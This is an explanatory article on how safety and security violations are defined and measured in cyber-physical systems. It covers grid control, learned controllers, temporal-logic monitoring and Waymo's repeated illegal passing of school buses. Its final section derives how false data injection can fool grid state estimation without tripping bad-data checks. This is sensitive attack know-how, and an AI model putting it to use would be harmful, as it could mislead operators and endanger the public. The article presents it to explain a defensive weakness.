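# Safety and security violations in cyber-physical systems, and why learned controllers must respect hard constraints

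## Cyber-physical systems and controllers that learn

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that software measures and steers in a closed loop. Examples include power grids, automated cars, aircraft, railways, water networks and factory robots. Until recently, the software in such systems consisted almost entirely of rules that engineers wrote by hand. Researchers and companies have begun to replace some of those rules with ones that a computer fits to data or finds by trial and error. Mistakes in this software can overload a power line, black out a city or make a car hit someone. Many engineers therefore hold that a controller trained from data should run such a system only if it respects hard constraints, which are conditions that must hold at every moment, even if breaking them would improve performance.

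### The control loop

The loop has four parts. Sensors measure the physical process, a controller turns the measurements into an action, actuators (motors, valves, switches, brakes) carry the action out, and the process responds. Then the sensors measure again. Engineers write one turn of the loop as

x(t+1) = f(x(t), a(t), w(t))

Here t counts time steps. The state x(t) is the list of quantities that describe the process at step t. For a grid, these are the voltages, line flows, generator outputs and switch positions. For a car, they are its own position and speed and those of everything nearby. The action a(t) is whatever the controller does at that step. The disturbance w(t) is everything that affects the process but that the controller does not choose, such as a cloud over a solar farm, a lightning strike or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. The function f represents the physics, and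 on a road also the behaviour of other people, that determines how the state changes from one step to the next.

The controller is a function, usually written π, so that a(t) = π(x(t)). This is slightly idealised, because a real controller has only measurements, some of them late or wrong, and must estimate the state from them. It must also act before w(t) is known. Because each action shapes the next state, a poor action now can leave only poor actions available later.

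### The layers of a power grid

A grid runs many of these loops at once, at very different speeds. Protection relays are the fastest. They measure current and voltage at the ends of lines and on transformers. When a tree touches a line and the current jumps, the relay trips a circuit breaker to disconnect the line, usually within about a tenth of a second. A person couldn't react that quickly, so engineers choose the relay's settings beforehand.

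Frequency and voltage control work over seconds. The current in a European grid alternates 50 times a second (60 in North America), and it keeps to that frequency only while generation matches consumption. If a large power plant fails, the remaining generators slow slightly and the frequency drops. Automatic governors on other plants then raise their output. Grid operators contract for such adjustments in advance and call them control energy. Swissgrid (2025), which operates Switzerland's high-voltage transmission grid, distinguishes primary, secondary and tertiary control energy by how quickly each must be available. Primary control stops the drop within seconds. Secondary and tertiary control are slower, and they restore the frequency and take over if the shortfall lasts. Voltage differs from place to place, so it is controlled more locally. A regulator on each large generator holds the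 voltage there at a setpoint.

Over minutes and hours, operators adjust where power comes from and which way it flows. Dispatch sets how much each plant produces. If a line is heading for an overload, the operator can redispatch, paying one plant to produce less and another, beyond the bottleneck, to produce more. The operator can instead change the grid's topology, the pattern of its connections, by switching. This can mean disconnecting a line, or splitting a substation so that some of its lines meet at one busbar (the conductor that joins them) and the rest at another. Both change the paths that current takes through the rest of the grid, and switching costs almost nothing in itself. NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, a 2025 report by Britain's system operator, puts the country's balancing costs at about £2.5 billion for 2023/24 and estimates that considering two or three switching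 actions together could save up to £75 million a year.

Human operators supervise all these loops from control rooms staffed around the clock. They choose setpoints, approve switching and handle whatever the automatic layers cannot.

### The parts of an automated car

An automated car runs the whole loop in a fraction of a second. First, perception software uses cameras, radar and often lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) to work out where the lanes, vehicles and people are and how fast they are moving. This estimates x(t) in the equation. Prediction software then forecasts what other road users will do over the next few seconds, which is a guess at the coming disturbances. Planning software picks a path and a speed based on that forecast. The last stage converts the plan into a steering angle and a pressure on the brakes or throttle, which conventional control theory usually does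 well.

Some developers train a single neural network to go from camera images to a planned path, which blurs the boundaries between the stages. The network must still do the same tasks under the same time pressure. At 50 km/h a car covers 14 metres every second, whereas a grid operator can often take ten minutes over a switching decision.

### How a controller learns

Engineers have two main ways to obtain a learned controller, meaning one whose rule π comes from data or from trial and error. The simpler is imitation. They collect many states and the action an expert took in each, then adjust the parameters of a function, nearly always a neural network, until its outputs match the expert's. The expert can be a human, as in recordings of driving, or a slow computer program. NESO describes networks that train on the output of classical optimisation methods and then predict good topologies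 without solving the underlying equations again.

Reinforcement learning does not require an expert. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that an agent interacts with an environment, receives rewards or penalties, and learns to maximise the total over time. The agent is the controller during training. For a grid, the environment is a simulator, because letting an untrained controller practise on the real grid would be too risky.

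*Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that learned to control voltages on a test grid with 14 buses (connection points) and five generators. The agent observed the grid's condition and chose a voltage setpoint for each generator, aiming to keep every bus between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal voltage. It began with no knowledge of the grid, and its rewards were low for the first few hundred episodes. In one episode, it needed two successive sets of setpoints to bring all the voltages back into range. Later, by episode 5,000, it corrected six out-of-range buses with a single set.

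What reinforcement learning maximises has an exact definition. Let R(x, a) be the reward for taking action a in state x. The expected return of a controller π is

J(π) = E[ R(x(0), a(0)) + γ R(x(1), a(1)) + γ² R(x(2), a(2)) + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a reward about eight hours ahead has a little over a third of the weight of an immediate one. The expectation E averages over the random starting state, the disturbances, and any randomness in the controller. Training changes the parameters of π to increase J(π). Some methods do this directly. Others, such as Q-learning, estimate the return that would follow each action in each state, and the controller then takes the action with the highest estimate.

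The designers must express everything they want through R. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, built a set of standard training tasks with engineers from grid operators in France, Britain and Germany. Their agents run a simulated grid for a month in five-minute steps, making more than 8,000 decisions. The reward at each step is a weighted sum of three terms: one for keeping the grid running, one for the spare capacity on the lines (negative when lines overload), and one for the cost of redispatch and energy losses. The designers choose the weights, and the agent can accept an overload in exchange for lower costs. Because J(π) is an average, a rare disaster affects it only in proportion to the disaster's probability.

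### Why engineers want learned controllers

Part of the answer is the number of choices. At a substation with two busbars, each line, generator and load can connect to either one. For L lines, G generators and D loads, Marchesini and colleagues give the number of possible rearrangements as

2^(L+G+D−1) − 2^(G+D) − 1

A substation with four lines, two generators and one load has 64 − 8 − 1 = 55 possible configurations. In the larger test grids, a single substation can have over 65,000, and two such substations together have more than four billion. Operators today change the topology by hand, relying on what has worked before. According to NESO's report, manual methods cannot process thousands of network nodes several times a day.

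Some large switching problems can be solved without learning. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) found exact switching plans for a full day, over a set of admissible topologies, by exploiting the way good plans divide into blocks of time. Marchesini and colleagues, by contrast, call optimal switching at scale intractable for existing methods. The 2026 paper used operational data from TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, but it planned a day ahead and used the DC model of power flow, a set of linear equations that leaves out voltage. According to NESO, no existing tool handles line loading, voltage and stability together, automatically and at scale. The exact plans therefore weaken the combinatorial argument for learning in day-ahead planning, but weaken it less for decisions in the next few minutes under the full physics.

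Speed is therefore the better argument. AI4REALNET (2026), a European research project on AI for grids, railways and air traffic, describes the traditional control-room tools as robust but sometimes too slow for real-time actions such as switching. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026) tested an optimiser on 71 past operating days from the German grid. It cut the simulated volume of redispatch by about 7%, but took a median of roughly 34 minutes of processor time for each hour of the day. A trained network does its heavy computation in advance. In *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents working on operational data from the East China Grid, which has more than 5,000 lines, needed under 20 milliseconds to choose new generator outputs. The two problems differ, so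 the ratio between the times means little, but only the shorter time is fast enough for frequency control.

Learning is also used for tasks whose rules nobody knows how to write. No engineer has written instructions that reliably locate the pedestrians in a camera image, but neural networks do this routinely. Judging whether a cyclist is about to pull out is a similar task. On the road, this is probably the most important reason to use learning, since automated cars would not exist without learned perception.

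### Where learned controllers act, and where they only advise

In late 2026 most machine learning in the power industry produces information for people. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service among its uses. ERCOT's review named two tools in use at the operator in 2025, neither of which operates switches. One forecasts battery charge and large flexible loads, and the other flags odd market prices. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reported that utilities use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance work, and that outputs that are uneven or impossible to audit hold back wider use.

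GridOptions, a tool in a TenneT control room, is closer to control but still advisory. It looks for congestion up to 24 hours ahead and offers operators several different plans, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. The operators choose a plan and carry it out themselves. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) presents it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room. However, GridOptions searches for good and varied plans, so it is not a learned controller in the sense above. NESO counted 13 transmission operators using some form of topology optimiser, but only a handful were trying machine learning, and the tools stayed in test environments or limited control-room support.

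Operators' statements also support this. Khan (2026), chief strategy officer of PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid."

Switzerland has gone further. Swissgrid (2026) reports that its Optimizer Autopilot forecasts how much control energy the grid will need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them without human intervention. At first the tool only gave advice, and operators used it so little that the company brought interns into the control centre to raise the usage rate. Swissgrid made it fully automatic between January and May 2025, though operators still oversee it and regularly check the results. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* page attributes the decisions to artificial intelligence, but does not make clear how much of the tool is learned.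 The description would fit a learned forecast feeding a conventional optimiser as well as it would fit a learned controller. The tool also works in a part of the grid where errors are less dangerous than in most others, because it chooses among reserves that Swissgrid has already contracted and the automatic reserve is held back for critical situations.

Cars are well ahead of grids here. Driverless taxis, including Waymo's, carry passengers on public roads in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat and no human approving each steering action beforehand. The cars use learned networks to perceive the road, to predict what other road users will do, and for a growing share of the planning, though companies publish few details about which parts are learned and which follow hand-written rules.

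## What counts as a safety violation

A requirement is a stated condition that a system's behaviour over time must meet, and a violation is behaviour that fails to meet it. Two examples of requirements are "keep every voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value" and "stop for a school bus and stay stopped until its lights go off". Neither is defined in terms of damage or injury, so a system can violate them without hurting anyone. People often dispute this point when a driverless car breaks a rule and nobody is hurt.

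### Failure, violation, hazard and harm

Harm is injury, damage or loss of service. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm in unfavourable circumstances, such as a hot power line sagging towards a tree, or a car moving past a bus while children board. A failure occurs when a part of the system does not do its job, such as when a sensor freezes, a breaker sticks or a person misreads a screen.

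Failures, violations and hazards can occur separately. If a relay fails but its backup trips the line on time, the grid stays within its limits. Driving software can meet its specification and still break a traffic law if the specification is wrong. A car that stops 20 centimetres over the line at a red light on an empty street violates the law but creates almost no hazard.

Harm can also occur without a clear violation. On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The car was travelling at 17 mph and braked but still hit the child, who reported minor injuries, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. It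 is not clear from these facts whether the car broke a traffic rule, for instance by going too fast for the conditions, but it clearly violated the requirement "never hit a pedestrian". Anyone who says that a system did or didn't commit a violation therefore has to say which requirement they mean.

### Where the limits come from

Most limits on a grid protect equipment or keep the grid stable, and engineers set them with a margin before damage begins. Low voltage makes motors draw more current and can end in a voltage collapse, while high voltage strains insulation. The 14-bus experiment described earlier used a band of 0.95 to 1.05, which is common in research. The European Union's 2017 System Operation Guideline, a regulation, sets 0.90 to 1.05 for the highest-voltage lines on the continent (300 to 400 kV) and 0.90 to 1.118 for those between 110 and 300 kV, so a voltage of 1.06 can be a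 violation on one line and acceptable on another.

The limit on a power line is mostly thermal. Current heats the metal, which expands, and the line sags towards whatever is beneath it. If the line stays too hot for long, it also weakens permanently. Heating takes minutes, so operators often give a line one rating for the current it can carry indefinitely and a higher one for the current it can carry for perhaps 15 minutes. An overload that is acceptable for ten minutes can therefore become a violation if it lasts twenty.

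Frequency limits are tighter. Under the same European regulation, the frequency should normally stay within 0.05 Hz of 50 Hz. After a very large loss of generation, it should settle within 0.2 Hz of 50 Hz and recover within 15 minutes. At 49 Hz, relays begin to disconnect customers automatically to protect the rest of the grid. Operators also follow the N-1 rule, which requires that the grid would stay within its limits if it lost any single component.

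Some road limits come from physics and some from law. The British Highway Code recommends a gap of at least two seconds to the vehicle in front on fast roads, and double that in the wet. Two seconds is 28 metres at 50 km/h and 61 metres at 110 km/h. The gap gives a driver time to notice braking and react, with a small margin in case the car in front brakes harder. School bus rules have a similar purpose but are plain prohibitions. In Texas, drivers approaching a stopped school bus that is displaying its stop signals must stop and stay stopped until the signals go off, the bus moves away or its driver waves them on.

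### Requirements written as formulas

Many of these limits depend on time, such as always staying within a band, returning within 15 minutes, or staying stopped until the lights go off. Ordinary language expresses such conditions loosely, so engineers who want a computer to check them need a formal language. The most common one for cyber-physical systems is signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004.

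A signal here is a record of how quantities change over time, such as a voltage trace or a car's position. Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018), in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, build formulas from simple comparisons such as x < c. "Not", "and", "or" and "if … then" combine the comparisons, and a few operators refer to time:

- G[a,b] φ ("always"): φ holds at every moment between a and b time units from now.
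- F[a,b] φ ("eventually"): φ holds at some moment in that interval.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds at some later moment, and φ holds at every moment before it.

The operators can be nested. For example, G(p → F[2,3] q) means that whenever p happens, q follows between two and three time units later. The time bound matters in practice because a controller could satisfy a plain "eventually" a year later.

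Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the operators "eventually" and "always" to separate a controller's goal from its safety constraint. The controller must eventually reach its destination, within the time allowed, and must always avoid touching obstacles. A controller that hasn't reached its destination may still do so in the time left, but once it touches an obstacle, it has violated the safety constraint regardless of what it does later.

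A formula gives a yes or a no. Engineers usually also want to know by how much, and for that they compute a robustness score, written ρ. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) traces the score to a 2010 paper by Alexandre Donzé and Maler. Jiang and colleagues give the rules, which work from the inside of a formula outwards:

- For a limit f(x) < d, the score is d − f(x), the distance to the limit.
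- For "φ and ψ", it is the smaller of the two scores. For "φ or ψ", it is the larger.
- For "not φ", it is the score of φ with its sign reversed.
- For "always φ", it is the lowest score of φ over the interval.
- For "eventually φ", it is the highest score of φ over the interval.

A positive score means the behaviour met the requirement, and a negative score means a violation. Researchers differ on how to interpret a score of exactly zero. *Koopman Temporal Logic and Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) counts it as satisfied, whereas *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats it as inconclusive. If the sensors are noisy, a score very near zero is unreliable under either convention.

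Suppose a grid bus has voltages of 1.00, 1.03, 1.06 and 1.04 at four successive steps, and the allowed band is 0.95 to 1.05. The margin at each step is the signed distance to the nearer limit, min(v − 0.95, 1.05 − v).

| Step | Voltage | Margin | Larger of this margin and the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1.06 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.04 | 0.01 | at least 0.01 |

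For the requirement "always in the band", the result is the lowest margin, −0.01, so the voltages violate it by 0.01. The requirement "back in the band within one step" is written G F[0,1] (in the band). Here "eventually" (F) first takes the larger of each margin and the next one, and "always" (G) then takes the lowest of those results, which is 0.01, so the voltages meet the requirement. Both requirements are reasonable, so whether an engineer can truthfully report "no violations" for these four measurements depends on which formula the software checked.

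If the record had stopped at step 2, nobody could yet say whether the voltage met the second requirement. Bartocci and colleagues describe monitors that return "inconclusive" in such cases. A monitor checking the requirement "always in the band" could have reported the violation at step 2.

The score is quick to compute. *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, by Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, describes an algorithm that takes time proportional to the length of the signal. However, the score covers only the recorded behaviour. According to Bartocci and colleagues, complete formal verification is impossible for cyber-physical systems in general, because nobody has an exact model of the physical world in which they operate. Engineers instead score many simulated runs and hope that these cover enough of the possibilities.

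The score also ignores how long a violation lasts. A voltage of 1.06 scores −0.01 on "always in the band" whether it lasts one step or an hour. Combining requirements means taking the smaller of their scores, but 0.01 of nominal voltage and 40 megawatts of line capacity can't be meaningfully compared until someone chooses a common scale. Standard signal temporal logic also has no operator that adds up time. For example, EN 50160, the European standard for public electricity supply, allows the ten-minute average voltage to differ from nominal by more than 10% for up to 5% of each week. Expressing a rule like that requires an extension such as the one in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025).

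### A driverless car and a school bus

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. An unoccupied driverless Waymo car was coming the other way. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, reconstructs what followed from video. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The car sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before the agent answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. In all, the Waymo car and five ordinary passenger vehicles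 passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

The bus law translates into an "until" formula: whenever a bus ahead has its stop signals on, the car stays short of the bus until the signals go off. This leaves out cases where the bus moves away or its driver waves traffic on. The car met a weaker requirement, to stop, but violated this one. The remote agent's wrong answer was a failure of one part of the system, the car moving beside a bus that was loading children was a hazard, and there was no harm. The agent being human doesn't change the classification, because the requirement applies to what the car does on the road and the agent is part of the system that drives it. The other five vehicles don't change it either, because their drivers were violating the same law.

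The case was one of many. The Austin school district's transport director told School Transportation News that Waymo's cars treat a school bus like a stop sign, and that some don't stop at all (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). A driver may leave a stop sign after stopping, so cars that treat a bus this way stop as the law requires but don't stay stopped.

Austin ISD could count how often Waymo's cars illegally passed its school buses because it had put cameras on all 519 buses in 2024. A letter from the district's lawyers to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), listed 19 violations between the start of the school year and 20 November, an average of 1.5 a week. In one case, a car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that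 Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Four days later, NHTSA asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) whether it had complied and whether it planned a recall. Waymo declined to suspend service but agreed to a recall, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

NHTSA had already opened an investigation on 17 October, after a news report about a Waymo car in Atlanta that stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, near children getting off. The agency knew of only one incident then, but Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that the likelihood of similar earlier incidents was high.

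### The recall and what followed it

On 10 December 2025, Waymo filed the recall, which covered the software in 3,067 vehicles. The company's explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that made them avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Software released on 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the road. Engineers identified the problem in October. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed new software that no longer prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

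Five of the 19 violations on the district's list came after Waymo told the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Some of those five cars may not have had the new software yet, since the rollout took until 17 November, but that can't explain the violations after that date. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test session, and by the transport director's account two or three more violations followed. The district's count reached 24 by mid-January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reported another on 25 March.

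In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Austin's published figures alone wouldn't produce that majority, since 19 of the 24 violations known by mid-January were already on the November list. NHTSA presumably has reports from elsewhere, or from Waymo itself. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March. If true, that is good news, though a citation depends on somebody seeing the car and reporting it.

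### Whether a learned component was at fault

It is not publicly known whether a learned component caused these violations. Waymo attributed the recalled behaviour to a changed method of prediction, a task for which the company uses learned networks, so a learned component may well have been involved. But the recall report does not specify whether the changed method was learned, and its field for a description of the cause is blank. The error also required a priority that let "don't block the bus" override "stay stopped for the bus". Engineers could have written that priority by hand, or a network could have learned it from data.

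The recall also does not account for every case. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, so at least seven of the 19 violations on Austin's list are not among them. The company dated the first known event of this kind to 22 September, but FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* dated the district's earliest videos to the first week of classes in August, so the violations probably had at least two causes.

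The remote agent's answer is the most obvious possible cause of the 12 January incident, but it doesn't explain why the car needed to ask about a bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms in clear daylight. The perception software may have classified the scene with low confidence, or Waymo's procedures may have required a human check. A month earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what role remote assistance played around school buses and which criteria allowed a car to proceed. The NTSB's March 2026 report named no probable cause, and the board was still investigating in November.

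In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of automated cars for about 30 years, writes that he would expect a car driven by end-to-end machine learning to struggle with exactly this kind of rare situation with its own special rule, because a stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post. He also warns against guessing the cause before the NTSB has finished its investigation. The cases are good evidence that an automated driving system can keep violating a clear rule after its developer believes it has fixed the problem, but they are much weaker evidence about machine learning itself.

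### The objection that nobody was hurt

Waymo conceded that passing a stopped school bus may raise the risk compared with staying put, though its recall report also gives some grounds for arguing that these violations mattered little. No collisions occurred, and the sensors that detect and avoid people "remained fully functional while driving past a stopped school bus". One could argue that the law exists to protect children, and that a car with sensors covering every direction can protect them by other means.

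The Santa Monica collision shows the weakness of relying on sensors. That car also had working sensors, and it braked, but the child came out from behind an SUV too late for the car to stop. A school bus is much bigger than an SUV, and children regularly walk out from behind it, so the rule requires drivers to stop before a child is visible.

The absence of injuries is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose each illegal pass carries the same independent probability p of injuring a child. The chance of 24 passes without an injury is (1 − p)^24, which is still 5% when p is about 0.12. So Austin's 24 passes can't exclude, at the usual 95% confidence, that roughly one in eight or nine such passes would injure a child. The true rate is surely far lower, because human drivers in Austin illegally pass school buses about 7,000 times a year, and a rate that high would have injured hundreds of children.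 But if the rate were one in 10,000, a fleet could break the law for years before an injury revealed the problem, while tracking violations would reveal it much sooner. Bartocci and colleagues point out that smaller events, such as an engine warming up while nobody turns on the cooling, often precede a catastrophe. European grid operators likewise classify voltage and frequency excursions as incidents even if every customer keeps power.

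A reader who replied to Koopman raised a different objection, that nearly everyone commits ten or more moving violations a day, and that if automated cars are much safer overall, it may be acceptable for them to do worse in a few rare situations. This is a serious argument about whether to allow the cars on the road, which depends partly on their crash rates, but the violations are still violations. The argument also depends on the company knowing in which situations its cars do worse, and in this case Waymo learned about at least some of its violations from a school district's cameras.

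Comparisons with human drivers are also unreliable. Waymo said that after the November update its cars did better than people around school buses, while Koopman's rough estimate is that they did perhaps ten times worse. A proper comparison needs the number of times each group met a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for its cars' number in December 2025, but publicly Waymo has given only a national figure of "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2026). At 1.5 violations a week, Waymo would account for a little under 1% of Austin's illegal passes over a school year. That would be worse than human drivers only if Waymo's cars make up a smaller share than that of the traffic that meets those buses.

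Violations are useful warnings only when the requirement is related to harm. A voltage of 1.051 for one second is a very weak predictor of harm, and a developer could reduce the number of such events without making anything safer. Violating the school bus rule is a much better indicator, because a car that passes a bus while children board is moving where a child may step out.

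## What counts as a security violation

"Security" has two meanings for a power grid. Operational security is the grid's ability to keep running after it suddenly loses a line, a generator or another component. Cybersecurity is the protection of its software, data and communications from attackers. A grid can have one without the other, but an attacker who falsifies measurements can make an operationally insecure grid look secure to its operators.

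### Surviving the loss of a component

*The Definition of Reliability in Light of New Developments in Various Devices* (Palermo, Ancell and colleagues, 2018) divides a grid's reliability into adequacy and security. A grid is adequate if it has enough plants and lines to meet demand. It is secure if it can withstand sudden disturbances, such as a short circuit or the unexpected loss of equipment. A city that gets all its power over one line has an insecure supply, even if the country has twice as many power stations as it needs.

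Operators usually test operational security with the N-1 rule. The System Operation Guideline, which EUR-Lex publishes, applies the rule to a list of contingencies that each operator keeps. A contingency is the loss of one component, or sometimes of several together. For line flows, the condition is

|F(l, k)| ≤ Fmax(l) for every contingency k on the list and every line l still in service

where F(l, k) is the flow on line l after contingency k, and Fmax(l) is that line's limit.

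Suppose two identical lines run side by side from a group of power plants to a city. Each is rated for 100 MW and carries 60 MW, so a monitor that checks only the present flows reports no violation. But if one line trips, all 120 MW moves to the other, which is then 20 MW over its limit. The grid is therefore not secure, even though its present flows are within limits. To comply with the N-1 rule, the operator could reduce the total to 100 MW, and each line would then normally carry half its rating.

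The margin is therefore +40 MW for the present flows and −20 MW for the flows after the worst contingency. The operator has to simulate the second number because the contingency hasn't happened and so can't be measured. The Guideline requires new simulations at least every 15 minutes.

The result also depends on what the operator could do after the loss. Under the Guideline, a line may run up to its higher short-term rating after a loss if the operator has an action ready to end the overload in time. If each line can carry 125 MW for 15 minutes, and a wind farm at the sending end can cut its output by 20 MW within 10 minutes, the same flows of 60 MW comply.

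Without such a plan, the two-line grid would be in the Guideline's alert state, because it is within its limits but at least one listed contingency would push it outside them even after remedial action. A grid enters the emergency state when it violates a limit. It also enters that state when the operator has lacked essential tools for monitoring, switching or analysis for more than 30 minutes, even if every voltage and flow is normal.

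Operators need not comply with the N-1 rule during switching sequences, while preparing and carrying out remedial actions, or (unless a member state decides otherwise) when the consequences would stay local. Complying with the rule doesn't guarantee that a grid will stay up, and at least one grid was N-1 secure shortly before it collapsed.

The rule is weakest against deliberate attacks. Lin, Alemzadeh and colleagues point out in *Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Attacks* that contingency analysis traditionally covers the loss of one or two devices, because engineers designed it for accidents. An attacker can target several components in different places. A grid with 5,000 lines has 5,000 possible single losses, about 12.5 million pairs and nearly 21 billion triples, so no operator can simulate them all every 15 minutes. The Guideline requires operators to list some multiple failures with a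 common cause if their probability or impact is high enough, which could cover some attacks, but only those that someone anticipated.

### Protecting the loop from attackers

Specialists usually sort cybersecurity requirements into three groups. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read information. Integrity means that only authorised people can change it. Availability means that information and functions are there when users need them.

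Confidentiality is often the most urgent of these for a bank or a hospital's records office, but integrity and availability normally come first in a control loop. Reading a voltage measurement doesn't change the voltage, but altering the measurement can make the controller respond to a problem that doesn't exist or ignore one that does. Late information can be as bad as none. According to Lin and colleagues, commands that protect grid equipment against short circuits must arrive within 166 milliseconds, and a surgical robot's software has one millisecond for each cycle of its control loop.

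Official guidance partly reflects this order. The US Department of Defense lists availability, integrity and human safety among the objectives for its control systems. In Industrial Cyber's *NIST SP 800-82 guidance recognizes importance of bringing about cybersecurity*, the critic Butrimas complains that guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, instead puts confidentiality first, as is usual for office systems. He argues that this order puts protecting data ahead of protecting the process.

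Confidentiality can still be a security requirement. In *Modeling Security in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Burmester, Magkos and Chrissikopoulos list requirements for a model of the pipelines that carried Russian gas through Ukraine to the European Union. For safety, each flow must stay below a critical level, and the gas leaving must match the gas entering, apart from small leaks. For security, Ukraine's share must equal 10% of the flow to northern Europe plus 5% of the flow to southern Europe. Ukraine must be able to verify its share, but the signals from the flow controllers must not reveal the other two flows. This confidentiality requirement makes integrity harder to check, because verification would be easy if all the flows were visible to everyone.

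Attackers can also stop operators from supervising a process. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. Its entry *Loss of View* (2020) describes a lasting loss of information about the equipment that staff can fix only at the equipment itself, though the process may continue normally. *Loss of Control* (2020) describes operators being unable to issue commands, even after the attacker has stopped interfering. In the control loop, the operator loses the state x(t) in the first case and the action a(t) in the second. The process then runs on whatever local automation remains, which may be enough until a disturbance requires a decision.

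An attacker can instead leave communications working and change the messages. Lin and colleagues explain that many older industrial devices neither encrypt messages nor check who sent them, partly because of the tight deadlines. A false command to open a breaker can therefore look exactly like a real one. Security software that looks for badly formed messages won't detect it, so defenders have to check the command against the physical condition of the grid. But that condition is estimated from measurements, which an attacker may also have changed.

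### False readings that agree with each other

Control-room software estimates a grid's state from many meter readings. In the linear DC model of power flow, the relationship between the two is

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown state quantities (voltage angles, which determine the flows) and e is the list of meter errors. The matrix H follows from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. Hx is what perfect meters would show in state x. Since there are normally more readings than unknowns, no state fits them all exactly. The software chooses the best fit

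x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹ HᵀW z

where W gives more weight to the more accurate meters.

The software then computes the leftover error, or residual, z − Hx̂, and reports bad data if its magnitude exceeds a threshold τ. Engineers choose τ from the known accuracy of the meters so that ordinary errors rarely cause an alarm.

For example, suppose two equally accurate meters measure the same flow of 60 MW. If one breaks and shows 80 MW, the best estimate is 70 MW, and each reading differs from it by 10 MW. If both show 80 MW, the estimate is 80 MW and both readings match it, so a check that compares readings with the estimate does not detect the error.

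Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same thing can happen across a whole grid. Suppose an attacker adds a list of false amounts a to the readings, and a = Hc for some list c. The false readings then look like those from a grid whose state differs from the real one by c. Because the estimate is a linear function of the readings, it moves by (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc, which is exactly c. The new residual is

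(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The false readings produce the same residual as the true ones, so if the true readings passed the check, the false ones pass too, whatever the threshold. The check can show only whether the readings are consistent with some possible state, which may not be the real one.

Contingency analysis also starts from the estimate, as a diagram in Kundur's *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid* shows. If falsified readings made the two lines in the earlier example appear to carry 45 MW each, the software would calculate that losing one would put 90 MW on the other, and it would report that the grid was secure. The true figure would be 120 MW. The same estimate would also mislead a learned controller, which may have its own vulnerability to manipulated inputs as well.

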